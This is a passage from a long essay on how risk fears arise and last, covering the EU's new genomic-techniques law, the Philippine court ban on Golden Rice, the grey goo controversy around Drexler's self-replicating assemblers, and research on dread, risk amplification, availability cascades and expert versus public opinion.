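European rules have since loosened for some plants. Gene editing, unlike the older methods, can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen place without leaving a gene from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants were subject to the full GM rules. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament adopted a law that replaces this approach, according to its *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). The vote was 431 to 201, with 29 abstentions, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update*.

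The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* explains the main rules. Plants with a few changes that conventional breeding could also have produced are classed as NGT-1 (for "new genomic techniques"), and the law treats them like ordinary plants once officials have confirmed that they qualify. Bags of NGT-1 seed must carry a label, and organic farmers may not use NGT-1 plants. Plants with larger changes remain under the GM rules, and national governments can still ban their cultivation. The law will apply two years after it comes into force, in the summer of 2028 at the earliest.

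No plant that tolerates herbicides or makes its own insecticide can qualify as NGT-1, however small the genetic change. This fits the evidence on herbicide-tolerant crops, since concerns about resistant weeds and heavy spraying have held up. Excluding insecticidal plants is harder to justify, because Bt crops have reduced insecticide spraying and have a good safety record.

Patents were a central issue in the final debate. Lawmakers rejected amendments to restrict patents on the plants. Instead, as Shaw notes in *European Parliament Approves NGT Regulation* (2026), developers must disclose the patents they know of that cover an NGT-1 plant. The organic farmers' federation IFOAM Organics Europe calls patents the most worrying unresolved issue. The Commission has promised to study their effects within a year of the law coming into force.

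Labelling rules for GM food in the United States are getting stricter. In 2025 a court ruled that the government had acted unlawfully when it exempted highly refined foods, such as soya oil, from having to disclose GM ingredients. The exemption will be void by January 2028, according to the Center for Food Safety, which brought the case.

### Golden Rice in the Philippine courts

The Philippines became the first country to approve Golden Rice for commercial growing in July 2021. Food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had already accepted it as safe, according to PhilRice, the government rice institute that developed it with the International Rice Research Institute. In October 2022, the day before officials approved Bt eggplant, MASIPAG, Greenpeace and others asked the Supreme Court to stop both crops by issuing a writ of *kalikasan*, a legal order that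 protects the right to a healthy environment.

The Supreme Court passed the case to the Court of Appeals, which ruled for the opponents on 17 April 2024. Ong (2024), the justice who wrote the decision, gave both legal and scientific reasons. Officials had admitted in the hearings that they did no independent monitoring of the crops, although the rules required it. The court also found that the safety committee for a field trial in Isabela province lacked the local elected official the law required. One member had been an elected village councillor, but the court refused to count her because she had signed as president of a federation of rural clubs. It therefore held that the trial permit was invalid, and that this made the commercial permit invalid too.

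Ong wrote that courts must apply the precautionary principle when "full scientific certainty" about a link to environmental damage is missing. She stopped both crops until the agencies submitted proof of safety. If proof meant certainty, no food could meet that standard, and her reasoning gives no comparable weight to the harm from vitamin A deficiency or from the insecticides that eggplant farmers spray. The agencies had failed to monitor the crops, but the court could have ordered them to start while farmers went on planting.

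The court also froze every new application for GM organisms in the country, including imports, until the agencies had improved their monitoring. NAST PHL's *More national scientists, academicians and top scientists signed* (2024) reports that dozens of leading Philippine scientists signed a statement objecting to the delay. In August 2024 the court lifted the wider freeze but kept the ban on the two crops, Inquirer reported.

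PhilRice appealed and, according to Arcalas in *Lift ban on Golden Rice, High Court urged* (2024), asked the Supreme Court to suspend the ban in the meantime. In December 2025 the court was still reviewing the case and the ban was still in force, according to the USDA report that Manila Bulletin cites. Davao Today referred in June 2026 to "Supreme Court rulings" on flaws in the Golden Rice and eggplant approvals, but probably meant the Court of Appeals' findings.

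Supporters of the crops have meanwhile tried to persuade judges directly. In the autumn of 2026, ISAAA and CropLife Philippines, a trade association for seed and pesticide companies, held a two-day event for judges that included a visit to a seed plant. Members of the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals took part. Opponents who worry about corporate influence can reasonably object to that, whatever the merits of the science.

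In April 2026 Philippine regulators approved the iron and zinc rice, which PhilRice also developed. Its developers expect it to supply 30 to 50% of the iron and zinc that young children and pregnant women need. MASIPAG wants the government to suspend it, and argues that malnutrition comes from poverty and low wages, which new rice will not fix. The developers still have to register a variety and test whether eating it improves nutrition.

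## Grey goo: a speculative fear and its withdrawal

Researchers could not test the fear of grey goo as they had tested the fears about GM crops, because the self-copying machines it involves do not exist. People argued from calculations instead, and most of the argument goes back to a few pages by the American engineer K. Eric Drexler.

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) was mainly a hopeful book about nanotechnology, by which he meant building things atom by atom. He imagined an "assembler", a robot arm smaller than a living cell that would join molecules by following instructions on a tape. With chemicals, energy and a small computer, an assembler could also copy itself. Drexler warned that artificial "bacteria" of this kind might escape, eat almost anything and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Nanotechnology enthusiasts called this the gray goo problem.

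### The arithmetic of doubling

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote the calculation that made the idea vivid. Drexler thought a self-copying machine would need fewer than 150 million atoms, and allowed a billion to be safe. If it placed a million atoms a second, it would finish a copy in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Each copy would then start building too, so the number of machines would double every 1,000 seconds. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, which is enough time for 36 doublings:

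2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736 machines.

If they were mostly carbon, these 68 billion machines would weigh between one and two milligrams in total. The danger comes from the later doublings, because at the same pace the machines would weigh a tonne after about 18 hours and more than the Earth after about 38. Drexler knew this could not happen, and added that the bottle of chemicals would run dry long before. The descendants of a single bacterium dividing every 20 minutes would also outweigh the Earth in under two days, but this has never happened because bacteria run out of food.

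### Energy, materials, error and heat

The calculation assumes that a machine never waits for power or parts, never makes a mistake and never overheats. Robert Freitas, then at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, examined most of these assumptions in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), starting with energy. Ordinary rock contains far too little energy to run such machines, and a day's sunlight supplies at most a tenth of the energy stored in the plants growing on the same area. The machines would therefore have to consume living things for fuel as well as carbon.

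The machines would also need other elements. The designs of the time used eight, and sulphur was the scarcest relative to what the machines needed. Freitas estimated that waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower. At that rate, Drexler's machine would take more than eleven hours to make one copy, so after ten hours there would still be only one machine. A design that used less sulphur would copy itself faster.

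Mistakes also slow the growth, because a faulty copy builds nothing. If half of all copies failed, the population would grow by half in each round instead of doubling, and after 36 rounds there would be about 2.2 million machines instead of 68 billion. Heat would make mistakes more common. Freitas cites Drexler's calculation that one kind of tiny force sensor would give a wrong reading 0.2% of the time at 27°C and 3% of the time at 227°C.

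Freitas thought that waste heat set a tighter limit on speed than energy or materials did. Ignoring heat, he calculated that a machine which copied itself every 100 seconds could turn all life on Earth into 1.2 trillion tonnes of machines in about two hours. He expected the chemistry to release about 100 million joules for each kilogram of machine, which gives

1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg × 10⁸ J/kg = 1.2 × 10²³ J.

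Over two hours, that heat would be about ninety times what the Earth's surface receives from the Sun. It would burn the biomass before the machines could consume it. Consuming it slowly enough to keep the warming to about 4°C would take around 20 months.

Grey goo would still end nearly all life if it took twenty months. Freitas argued that people would notice the heat early enough to stop the machines. But his proposed defences were other nanomachines of similar sophistication, which do not exist either. His limit also depends on the machines' chemistry wasting energy. Machines a thousand times more efficient could complete the last doubling in about 1,000 seconds, though he knew of no design that could achieve this.

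Freitas's analysis is more reassuring about accidents than about attacks. Machines drifting on the wind from one laboratory would need more than three weeks to spread around the world. Releasing them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites could cut that to about six hours, but this would have to be done on purpose. He also thought that a machine able to digest every kind of living matter would take years of deliberate design and was very unlikely to arise by accident.

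### How the alarm spread

Few people outside nanotechnology worried about grey goo before April 2000, when *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) warned readers of *Wired* magazine that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make humans an endangered species. Bill Joy was chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. He argued that something that copies itself, unlike a bomb that explodes once, can do damage far beyond the original act, even if the person who released it meant well. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) called the essay a landmark and complained that sensationalists had seized on its quotation from the Unabomber, Theodore Kaczynski.

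Joy wanted scientists to give up research on self-copying technologies, a course he called "relinquishment". A conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 1998 had first made Joy uneasy, but Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril* that the technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were a better answer.

Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) dramatised the fear with a story about swarms of tiny machines that escape from a laboratory in Nevada, reproduce and hunt people. In April 2003, British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo. Prost (2004) repeated the story in *Nanosciences et nanotechnologies*, a note from the French embassy in London, and said that reading *Prey* had influenced Charles. But Charles had already written in a newspaper article in July 2004 that he had never used the expression "grey goo" and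 did not believe self-copying robots would devour the planet. He did want people to discuss the risks of nanotechnology more generally.

According to Green Liberal Democrats' *Will grey goo take over the world?*, so few people knew anything about the subject that journalists seem to have relied on Drexler's book, by then 17 years old. They could also quote Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who had just written that grey goo broke no known law of physics. That is weak evidence of danger, because the laws of physics allow many machines that nobody will ever build.

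The best-organised opposition came from the ETC Group, a campaign group based in Canada that had also fought GM crops. It compared runaway self-copying machines to cancer cells. From 2002 it called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials, but its main concern was that tiny particles might be toxic. No government agreed. There is also little sign that the wider public was frightened. In a British survey in January 2004, only 29% of adults said they had heard of nanotechnology, and 19% could offer any definition.

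### Smalley's objections and Drexler's answers

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering the carbon molecules known as buckyballs, thought the idea was impossible. He made two objections in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, a September 2001 article in Scientific American. The first, which he called the "fat fingers" problem, was that a machine placing one atom precisely would also have to control the atoms around it, and the manipulators would not all fit because they are made of atoms themselves. The second, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that an atom would stick to the manipulator holding it, so the machine often could not release it in the right spot.

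Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machine would hold a reactive molecule and press it against another at a chosen place, where the two would undergo an ordinary chemical reaction. Ribosomes, the parts of living cells that make proteins, do something similar. They join small molecules in the order that genetic instructions specify, without needing to grip every atom.

The two men continued the argument in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, a chemistry magazine exchange introduced by Baum (2003). Smalley accepted that something like a ribosome might work, but said it would need water, and asked how it could then make materials that living things cannot, such as steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his machines would work without water, like a factory. Smalley also feared that talk of such dangers would turn the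 public against nanotechnology, and accused Drexler and his allies of having "scared our children".

Smalley's claim about water was too strong. Chemists had known since the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents with very little water. In a June 2004 letter reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim. The "fingers" objections were also incomplete because, as Freitas and Merkle point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, these objections concern building with single molecules. Self-copying is a separate matter, and bacteria already do it.

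The New Atlantis (2004) claimed that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's kind of nanotechnology. But Drexler had not shown that it would work, either. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the question for Congress and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing might become. Twenty years later, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler.

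### What Drexler withdrew

In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another nanotechnology researcher, published *Safe exponential manufacturing*. They argued that useful manufacturing does not need machines that can operate in the wild. Tiny tools could instead sit in fixed positions inside a desktop factory supplied with purified chemicals, mains electricity and instructions from a computer. Such a factory could make the parts for a second one, so the number of factories could double, but each new factory would stop working once disconnected.

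A machine that could survive outdoors would also have to find and digest varied food, produce its own power and carry its own instructions. These abilities are difficult to design and make the machine worse at manufacturing. Drexler (2004) argued in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that nobody therefore has a reason to build anything like it, and that the scenario is an "obsolete distraction".

The withdrawal was only partial. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), the press release for the paper, said that nanotechnology could be "inherently safe", but it also quoted Drexler as saying that runaway replicators were possible in theory. He no longer thought dangerous replicators would be a natural by-product of nanotechnology, but he still thought somebody could build one.

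The argument from incentives works well against fears of an industrial accident but less well against fears of deliberate harm. Drexler wrote that the chief danger was what people would choose to do with powerful technologies in a competitive world. An Australian newspaper reported him as saying that weapons that did not copy themselves were a far more serious danger than grey goo.

He did not regret raising the risks. In 1986 he had feared that the public would be so taken with nanotechnology's benefits that they would ignore its dangers. But he regretted the catchy name, and thought that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less attention. He also complained that scientists in other fields, anxious to avoid having their own work associated with grey goo, had wrongly denied that his original ideas were possible.

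### Nanoparticles

By then most people who worked in "nanotechnology" were not trying to build Drexler's machines. Many made materials from very small particles, such as the titanium dioxide in some sunscreens. Unlike Drexler's machines, these particles exist, so toxicologists can test them. They have a large surface area for their weight, which can make them more reactive, and they can reach parts of the body that larger particles cannot. The ETC Group noted that some can pass from the blood into the brain, which is useful for delivering drugs but harmful if the particles are toxic.

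Some of the test results were worrying. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues in Edinburgh injected carbon nanotubes, which are tiny hollow fibres, into the abdomens of mice. Long, straight ones caused inflammation and scarring like that from long asbestos fibres, but short or tangled ones did not. The study did not show that workers would get cancer, because they would inhale nanotubes rather than be injected with them, but it was a good reason to keep the fibres out of the air. Other results were less reliable. A 2004 report that buckyballs damaged the brains of fish became doubtful when later experiments suggested that a solvent used to prepare the buckyballs could cause similar harm.

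After the headlines about Prince Charles, the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Many participants in one of their workshops thought self-copying nanorobots were probably physically impossible, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003). Some experts there were more concerned about nanotubes and other nanoparticles and wanted further research on them.

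The two academies published their main report in July 2004. They found no evidence that anyone would develop self-copying machines in the foreseeable future, and dealt with grey goo in an annex. Their main safety recommendations concerned nanoparticles. They advised regulators to treat these as new substances and companies to release as few as possible until more was known. The following month, Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) called visions of grey goo "probably wide of the mark".

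Research and rules on nanoparticles followed. Since 2013 cosmetics companies in the EU have had to name nanomaterials on their labels, and since 2020 chemical manufacturers there have had to provide specific safety information about them. These rules may or may not be worth their cost, but the fear of grey goo did not directly cause them. It may have helped indirectly by drawing attention to a subject that few people had heard of.

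### Nanotechnology and an early AI-risk organisation

People sometimes claim that fear of nanotechnology helped to start the movement that now warns about AI. One way to check this is to look at the early plans of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder, set out his strategy in *The Plan to Singularity* around the time the institute began in 2000. He wanted to create an AI more intelligent than people by 2010, or preferably 2005. He described this as the probable deadline for "beating other, more destructive technologies into play", and then mentioned nanotechnology.

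The claim is partly true, but the fear was originally a reason to build advanced AI quickly. The dangers of AI itself became the institute's main concern over the next few years.

Grey goo was not the main nanotechnology fear in these circles either. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, tentatively ranked the ways humanity might come to a sudden end. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, badly programmed superintelligence fourth and accidental grey goo sixth.

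### Whether grey goo belongs in the comparison

The reaction to grey goo cost very little compared with the opposition to nuclear power or GM crops. In December 2003 the United States passed a law that authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research over four years and called for a study covering self-copying machines. In 2000 the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, published voluntary guidelines stating that such machines must not be able to copy themselves in the natural environment. Grey goo is one of the alarms that led to little binding regulation, so it cannot be an example of overreaction in the strict sense.

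Nobody has been able to test the fear of grey goo, so it has not been proven a false alarm. The later work suggested that a disaster was much less likely than Joy's readers might have supposed, and would be much slower than the "matter of days" in Drexler's warning. That is good evidence that at least the popular version of the fear was exaggerated.

Grey goo is also a poor example of a risk society concern. The feared harm was physical and irreversible, and experts argued about it in technical terms. But few scientists outside nanotechnology circles took the danger seriously, and the public alarm lasted only about four years. The warning came from the technology's best-known advocate, and there was no accident to blame on a company or regulator. Nuclear power and genetically modified crops therefore have to be the main evidence for the argument that a worry can have the features of a risk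 society concern and still be overblown.

A more recent warning about something that copies itself had much broader scientific support. In December 2024, 38 scientists urged in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Like Drexler, some of them had hoped to build what they warned against. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had worked towards making a mirror cell before giving it up. But her co-authors also included specialists in immunology, ecology and plant disease, and the group published a technical report of about 300 pages with the warning.

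Scientists also had firmer grounds for warning about mirror bacteria than for fearing grey goo. Ordinary bacteria show that a microscopic self-replicator can feed itself and spread in the wild. Chemists have made mirror-image proteins, and experiments show that the body's enzymes struggle to break them down and that the proteins tend to provoke weak immune responses. The scientists inferred that mirror bacteria might infect people, animals and plants with little resistance. They were less certain whether the bacteria would find enough food they could use, and thought that building one was at least ten years away.

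## Why such fears spread and last

Public alarm about grey goo lasted about four years. Fear of nuclear power has lasted more than fifty years and fear of GM food nearly thirty, although nobody has shown that an approved GM crop made anyone ill. Psychologists, sociologists and legal scholars have tried to explain how a small hazard can cause so much worry for so long. Their explanations also suggest how scientists might come to support a mistaken fear.

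### Dread and unfamiliarity

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, to rate 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Some rated the risk of death from each, giving the safest item 10 and an item twice as risky 20. They also scored the items on nine scales, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether it is new and whether it kills many people at once.

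Many of these scores rose and fell together, so the researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding such overlaps, to reduce the nine scales to two factors, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is high for risks that people fear instinctively and expect to be catastrophic and fatal. Unfamiliarity, which Slovic called "unknown risk", is high for risks that are new, poorly understood and slow to cause harm.

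In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online. The risks ranked in much the same order as in 1978, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean an identical order). Nuclear power came second with 64, behind handguns with 77, while cars scored 50 and X-rays 20. Of the 30 items, people considered nuclear power the most dreaded, the most likely to kill if something went wrong, the hardest to control, the least voluntary and the newest. Yet they thought scientists understood its risks about as well as those of the average item. Only 33 of the 75 people rated the risks, so the exact scores are not very reliable.

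In 1987, Slovic mapped 81 hazards by dread and unfamiliarity. GM food was not among them, but "DNA technology" was near the extreme for unfamiliarity and above average for dread. Reactor accidents were near the extreme for dread and also unfamiliar.

Slovic and his colleagues had earlier compared lay people with fifteen experts in *Rating the Risks*. League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, while the experts ranked it 20th. The experts' ratings closely followed the number of people each item killed in a year, but lay people's did so only loosely. Lay people expected nuclear power to kill few people in an ordinary year, but for a disastrous year, nearly 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. Much of the disagreement was therefore about the worst case, which a few decades of accident records cannot settle.

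Fifteen experts is a small group, and later research made the contrast less clear. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed nine such studies and found little evidence that experts judge risks differently from the public, or more accurately. The claim that nuclear power kills fewer people than coal is based on counts and projections of deaths, not on these ratings.

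Dread and unfamiliarity explain why people fear some small risks more than larger ones, but unfamiliarity usually wears off. MacKrill, Witthöft and colleagues recall in *Health Scares* (2023) that when bicycles were new, people thought riding them would cause hernias and curved spines, and that women might succumb to "cyclemania". The worry faded as cycling became ordinary. Few people get used to a reactor, but knowing a plant or its staff seems to reduce concern, the psychologist Nick Pidgeon told a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Understanding the Societal Challenges Facing Nuclear Power* (2022).

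### How society amplifies a risk

Psychological surveys start with the fears people already have. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain what happens between an accident and the public's response to it. They borrowed the idea of amplification from communications theory, in which a signal grows stronger or weaker as it passes from sender to receiver.

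The process begins with an event, such as an accident, a leak or a worrying study. Scientists, officials, journalists, campaigners and friends pass on the news, and Kasperson and colleagues call each of them an amplification station. Each station selects some of the information, interprets it and adds its own associations. Worry tends to grow with heavy coverage, public arguments between experts, dramatic stories and powerful images such as a mushroom cloud. During the Three Mile Island accident, for example, journalists warned that a hydrogen bubble might blow the reactor apart.

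People also consider what an event implies about the future, which Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value. A train crash that kills many passengers may change little, because people understand trains. A small reactor accident can alarm a whole country if it suggests that the operators do not understand or control the reactor.

In the second stage, people act on their interpretation. They protest, sell their houses or demand new rules, and these actions become news. After Switzerland destroyed 200 tonnes of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, sales from all producers fell by more than 25%, although French makers of the same cheese had expected to gain customers. The response can even increase the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although these are the riskiest phases of running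 a reactor.

Experiments support part of this account. Jagiello and Hills (2018) gave people balanced information about a technology and asked each to write a message for the next person in a chain. The messages contained more negative statements as they passed down the chain, especially when the subject was highly dreaded. Showing people the original information again did not remove the bias, but people who already knew more about the subject were less affected.

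Society can also play down a hazard. Kasperson and colleagues mention radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in houses. The US Environmental Protection Agency attributes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year to it, an estimate based on the same kind of linear model that critics of nuclear power rely on. Yet radon draws little public protest. In *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, Kasperson (2012) considers low-level radiation an especially clear case of strong public concern about risks that experts rate as minor. Radon shows that this concern depends on the source of the radiation.

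The framework describes past reactions better than it predicts new ones. In 1996 British shops began selling a GM tomato paste, and it outsold the ordinary kind, according to Howarth in *A 'superstorm'*. Newspapers turned against GM food two years later. No one in 1996 could have used a list of amplification stations to predict which reaction to expect.

### Cascades of belief

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe how a belief can spread even when few people have checked it. They begin with the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. A vivid event starts people talking, and the talk makes the danger easier to imagine. The danger then seems more likely, which leads to more talk.

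Fears spread partly through decisions that are reasonable for each person. Suppose the people of a town decide one after another whether a new phone mast is dangerous. The mast is safe, and each person has private evidence that is right two times in three. Each also hears what everyone before them decided, and follows their own evidence if the two sides balance. If the first two people are misled, they both decide that the mast is dangerous. The third person and everyone after her then sensibly agree, even if their own evidence suggests it is safe.

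The chance that the first two are both misled is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9. The chance that both are right is 4/9. If they disagree, the next pair starts afresh. The chance that the town ends up wrongly convinced is therefore

(1/9) ÷ (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5.

Almost everyone would agree in a poll, but their agreement would depend on the evidence of two people. If everyone had reported their own evidence instead, a large town would almost certainly have got the answer right. The error can also go the other way, and one town in five with a dangerous mast would conclude it was safe.

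Kuran and Sunstein add a second motive, reputation. Once a belief seems to be the norm, people who doubt it may repeat it or keep quiet to avoid disapproval, so others hear less disagreement. Activists, politicians and companies who understand this can try to set off a cascade. Environmental groups publicise accidents, and businesses that want to limit lawsuits publicise absurdly large damages awards. Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns often do good by forcing people to discuss a neglected problem.

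One of their examples of a harmful cascade is Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples. In February 1989 the television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast a campaign group's warning that it would give some children cancer. Schools stopped serving apples, and the manufacturer withdrew Alar within months. A breakdown product of Alar caused tumours in laboratory animals, but the group's estimate of the risk was several times the government's. The panic was also short. A cascade can explain how a fear spreads in weeks, but a fear that lasts for decades needs a further explanation.

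### Campaigners, rules and officials

Campaign groups have permanent staff who can keep a fear going, and they can carry their arguments from one issue to the next. The sociologist Allan Mazur traces an example in *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?* (1996). In the 1950s left-wing Americans protested against fallout from nuclear tests, while right-wing ones protested against adding fluoride to drinking water. Few people joined both movements, but the two made almost the same argument, that misguided leaders were exposing everyone to tiny doses of an invisible poison that built up in the body. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) applied the same ideas to pesticides, which it explicitly compared with radiation. After the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere, many activists moved on to the Vietnam War. Worry about low-level radiation returned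 in the late 1960s, this time over nuclear power stations.

Greenpeace began in 1971 as a protest against an American nuclear test in Alaska, and later campaigned against both nuclear power and GM crops. A group that depends on donations has reason to keep publicising a danger, and admitting a mistake would embarrass it. Some groups do change their minds, however. Finland's Green party, which had left two governments over new reactors, voted in 2022 to support nuclear power.

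Rules can also prolong a fear. A government restricts a product because people are worried, and people take the restriction as a sign that the product is dangerous. MacKrill and colleagues describe a similar dilemma in public health, where strong measures against a disease can increase anxiety about it. A ban also keeps people from becoming familiar with the product. But rules sometimes reassure people. After Vermont required labels on GM food in 2016, opposition to GM food in the state fell by about a fifth relative to the rest of the country, according to a study by Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk.

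Officials cannot use the precautionary principle to decide which fears to act on, because refusing a technology also has risks. Sunstein (2005) argues in *Precautions against What?* that people who apply the principle usually guard against whichever danger comes to mind most easily. Judges who stop Golden Rice can easily imagine a contaminated field, but not a particular child who will go blind without the rice.

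Officials have a further reason for caution. Suppose a new product would save ten lives a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing a hundred people. On average it would save ten people a year and kill one, so it should be approved. But the official who approves it will face an inquiry if the hundred people die, whereas if she refuses, nobody will know which ten people it would have saved. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the US Food and Drug Administration, complained in 1974 that he could not find a single congressional inquiry into the agency's failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising its approvals were too frequent to count.

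The imbalance is smaller when the people harmed by delay know who they are. In 1988 AIDS activists besieged the agency's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency did speed up access. The economists Viscusi and Gayer argue more generally that governments have behavioural and political biases of their own. The Mercatus Center, which favours free markets, partly funded their work, but Schmidt described the same problem while working for a regulator.

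### Scientists and the public

In 2014 the Pew Research Center surveyed about 2,000 American adults and 3,700 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a large scientific society. It found that 88% of the scientists thought GM food was generally safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public. This gap of 51 percentage points was the largest in the survey. The gap on building more nuclear power plants was only 20 points, with 65% of scientists and 45% of the public in favour.

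Whether GM food is safe to eat is a question of fact, but whether to build more reactors also depends on money, and a scientist who thinks reactors are safe may oppose building more because they cost too much. The surveys also showed that about two-thirds of adults thought scientists lacked a clear understanding of the health effects of GM crops, so the public was not knowingly rejecting what scientists believed.

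Opinion on nuclear power has since moved towards the scientists' view. In 2025 Pew found that 59% of Americans favoured more nuclear plants, up from 43% in 2020. A Pew survey in 2019 and 2020 found that 38% of Americans thought GM food unsafe and 27% thought it safe, while most of the rest said they did not know enough. Unlike the 2014 question, this one included that answer as an option, so the results are not directly comparable.

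For a 2019 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked about 500 Americans how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they thought they understood it, then gave them a true-or-false test of science and genetics. The stronger people's opposition, the better they thought they understood the subject and the worse they did on the test. The researchers found a similar pattern in France and Germany, and for gene therapy, but not for climate change. In 2022, Nicholas Light, Fernbach and others reported that the pattern also held overall across seven disputed subjects, including nuclear power.

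In a British survey that Cristina Fonseca and colleagues published in 2023, however, people with strongly negative attitudes to science and people with strongly positive ones were both confident of their understanding. The enthusiasts did better on the test. Overconfidence may therefore come from holding a strong opinion either way. A test of general science also does not measure whether somebody understands seed patents or weedkillers, which are among the better reasons to object to GM crops.

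### What "expert-informed" means

People who know little about genetics can still quote someone who knows a great deal. Árpád Pusztai and Gilles-Éric Séralini were trained scientists with research posts, and in 2015 about 300 people signed a published statement that there was no scientific consensus on the safety of GM crops. In the Pew survey, 11% of scientists thought GM food was unsafe. If the AAAS's roughly 120,000 members held the same views as those surveyed, some 13,000 of them would have thought so, far more than signed the statement. Campaigners could therefore find enough qualified critics for every conference and television debate, even though nearly nine scientists in ten disagreed with those critics.

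"Expert-informed" can mean that some qualified people share a worry, or that most specialists who have examined the evidence share it. Fear of eating GM food was expert-informed only in the weaker sense. The view that low doses of radiation may cause some cancers has much broader support, including from the bodies that set safety limits, although few specialists endorse the largest estimates of deaths from Chernobyl. Some of the most cited AI researchers warn about AI, so that warning has more expert support than the weaker sense requires.

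The mechanisms described so far can easily produce weak expert support for a fear. Journalists look for a critic to balance a story, campaigners invite the same few scientists to speak, and public argument between experts increases the worry. Broad agreement is harder to produce this way. Kuran and Sunstein note that people with plenty of information of their own may resist a cascade, and specialists have the most. But Kuran and Sunstein also describe local cascades within small groups. If the members of one research field mostly read and hire one another, a thousand signatures may represent only a few independent judgements. Agreement among people from separate fields who have checked the evidence for themselves is much better support.

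The majority can also be complacent. Mazur describes how doctors treated children's infected tonsils with X-rays for years before it emerged that this caused thyroid cancer. Mazur himself had the treatment in 1944. Shoe shops let children look at their toes through X-ray machines. The 1934 international radiation limit was meant to prevent visible skin damage, because experts believed that this would prevent cancer too. The pathologist Harrison Martland had been warning since 1925 that minute amounts of radium were killing women who painted watch dials, but few people applied his findings more widely.

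### When distrust is reasonable

Some people object to a technology for reasons that have little to do with how many deaths it causes. Scientific American's *Why Do White Men and Scientists Tend to Downplay the Risks* points out that Pope Francis objected to genetic modification partly on religious grounds, which a feeding trial could not settle. Others object to giving a few companies control of the food supply, or to facing a risk they never agreed to. Someone who lives beside a nuclear waste store while people elsewhere use the electricity can reasonably call that unfair, even if the risk is small.

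Such objections also help to explain why safety studies change so few minds. In a 2016 American survey by Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin, 64% of people opposed GM food, and seven in ten of these opponents said it should be prohibited whatever its risks and benefits. Similarly, *The Role of Affect and Worldviews as Orienting Dispositions* (Peters and Slovic, 1996) found that people's general outlook on society and the emotional images they associated with nuclear power both strongly predicted whether they supported it.

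This affects what governments should do about mistaken fears. Kuran and Sunstein wanted to insulate officials from public pressure and give people better scientific information. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2006), a reply to Sunstein's later work, argues that disputes about risk are partly disputes about how people should live, and that experts who settle them by cost-benefit analysis also settle the moral questions without admitting it. That is a fair objection to leaving the whole decision to experts, but it does not make false claims true. For example, a voter is entitled to oppose GM food because she dislikes Monsanto, though her dislike is not evidence that the food causes cancer.

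Distrust of experts can also be reasonable on factual questions. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive toxicology*, found that toxicologists in industry, universities and government differed from one another as well as from the public, and were sharply divided over whether animal tests can predict harm to people. Because employers fund research and careers, people have reason to discount a company scientist's reassurance. They have the same reason to discount some warnings, such as the one from Séralini's rat study, which supermarket chains with an interest in selling GM-free food helped to fund.

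### Real hazards spread in the same way

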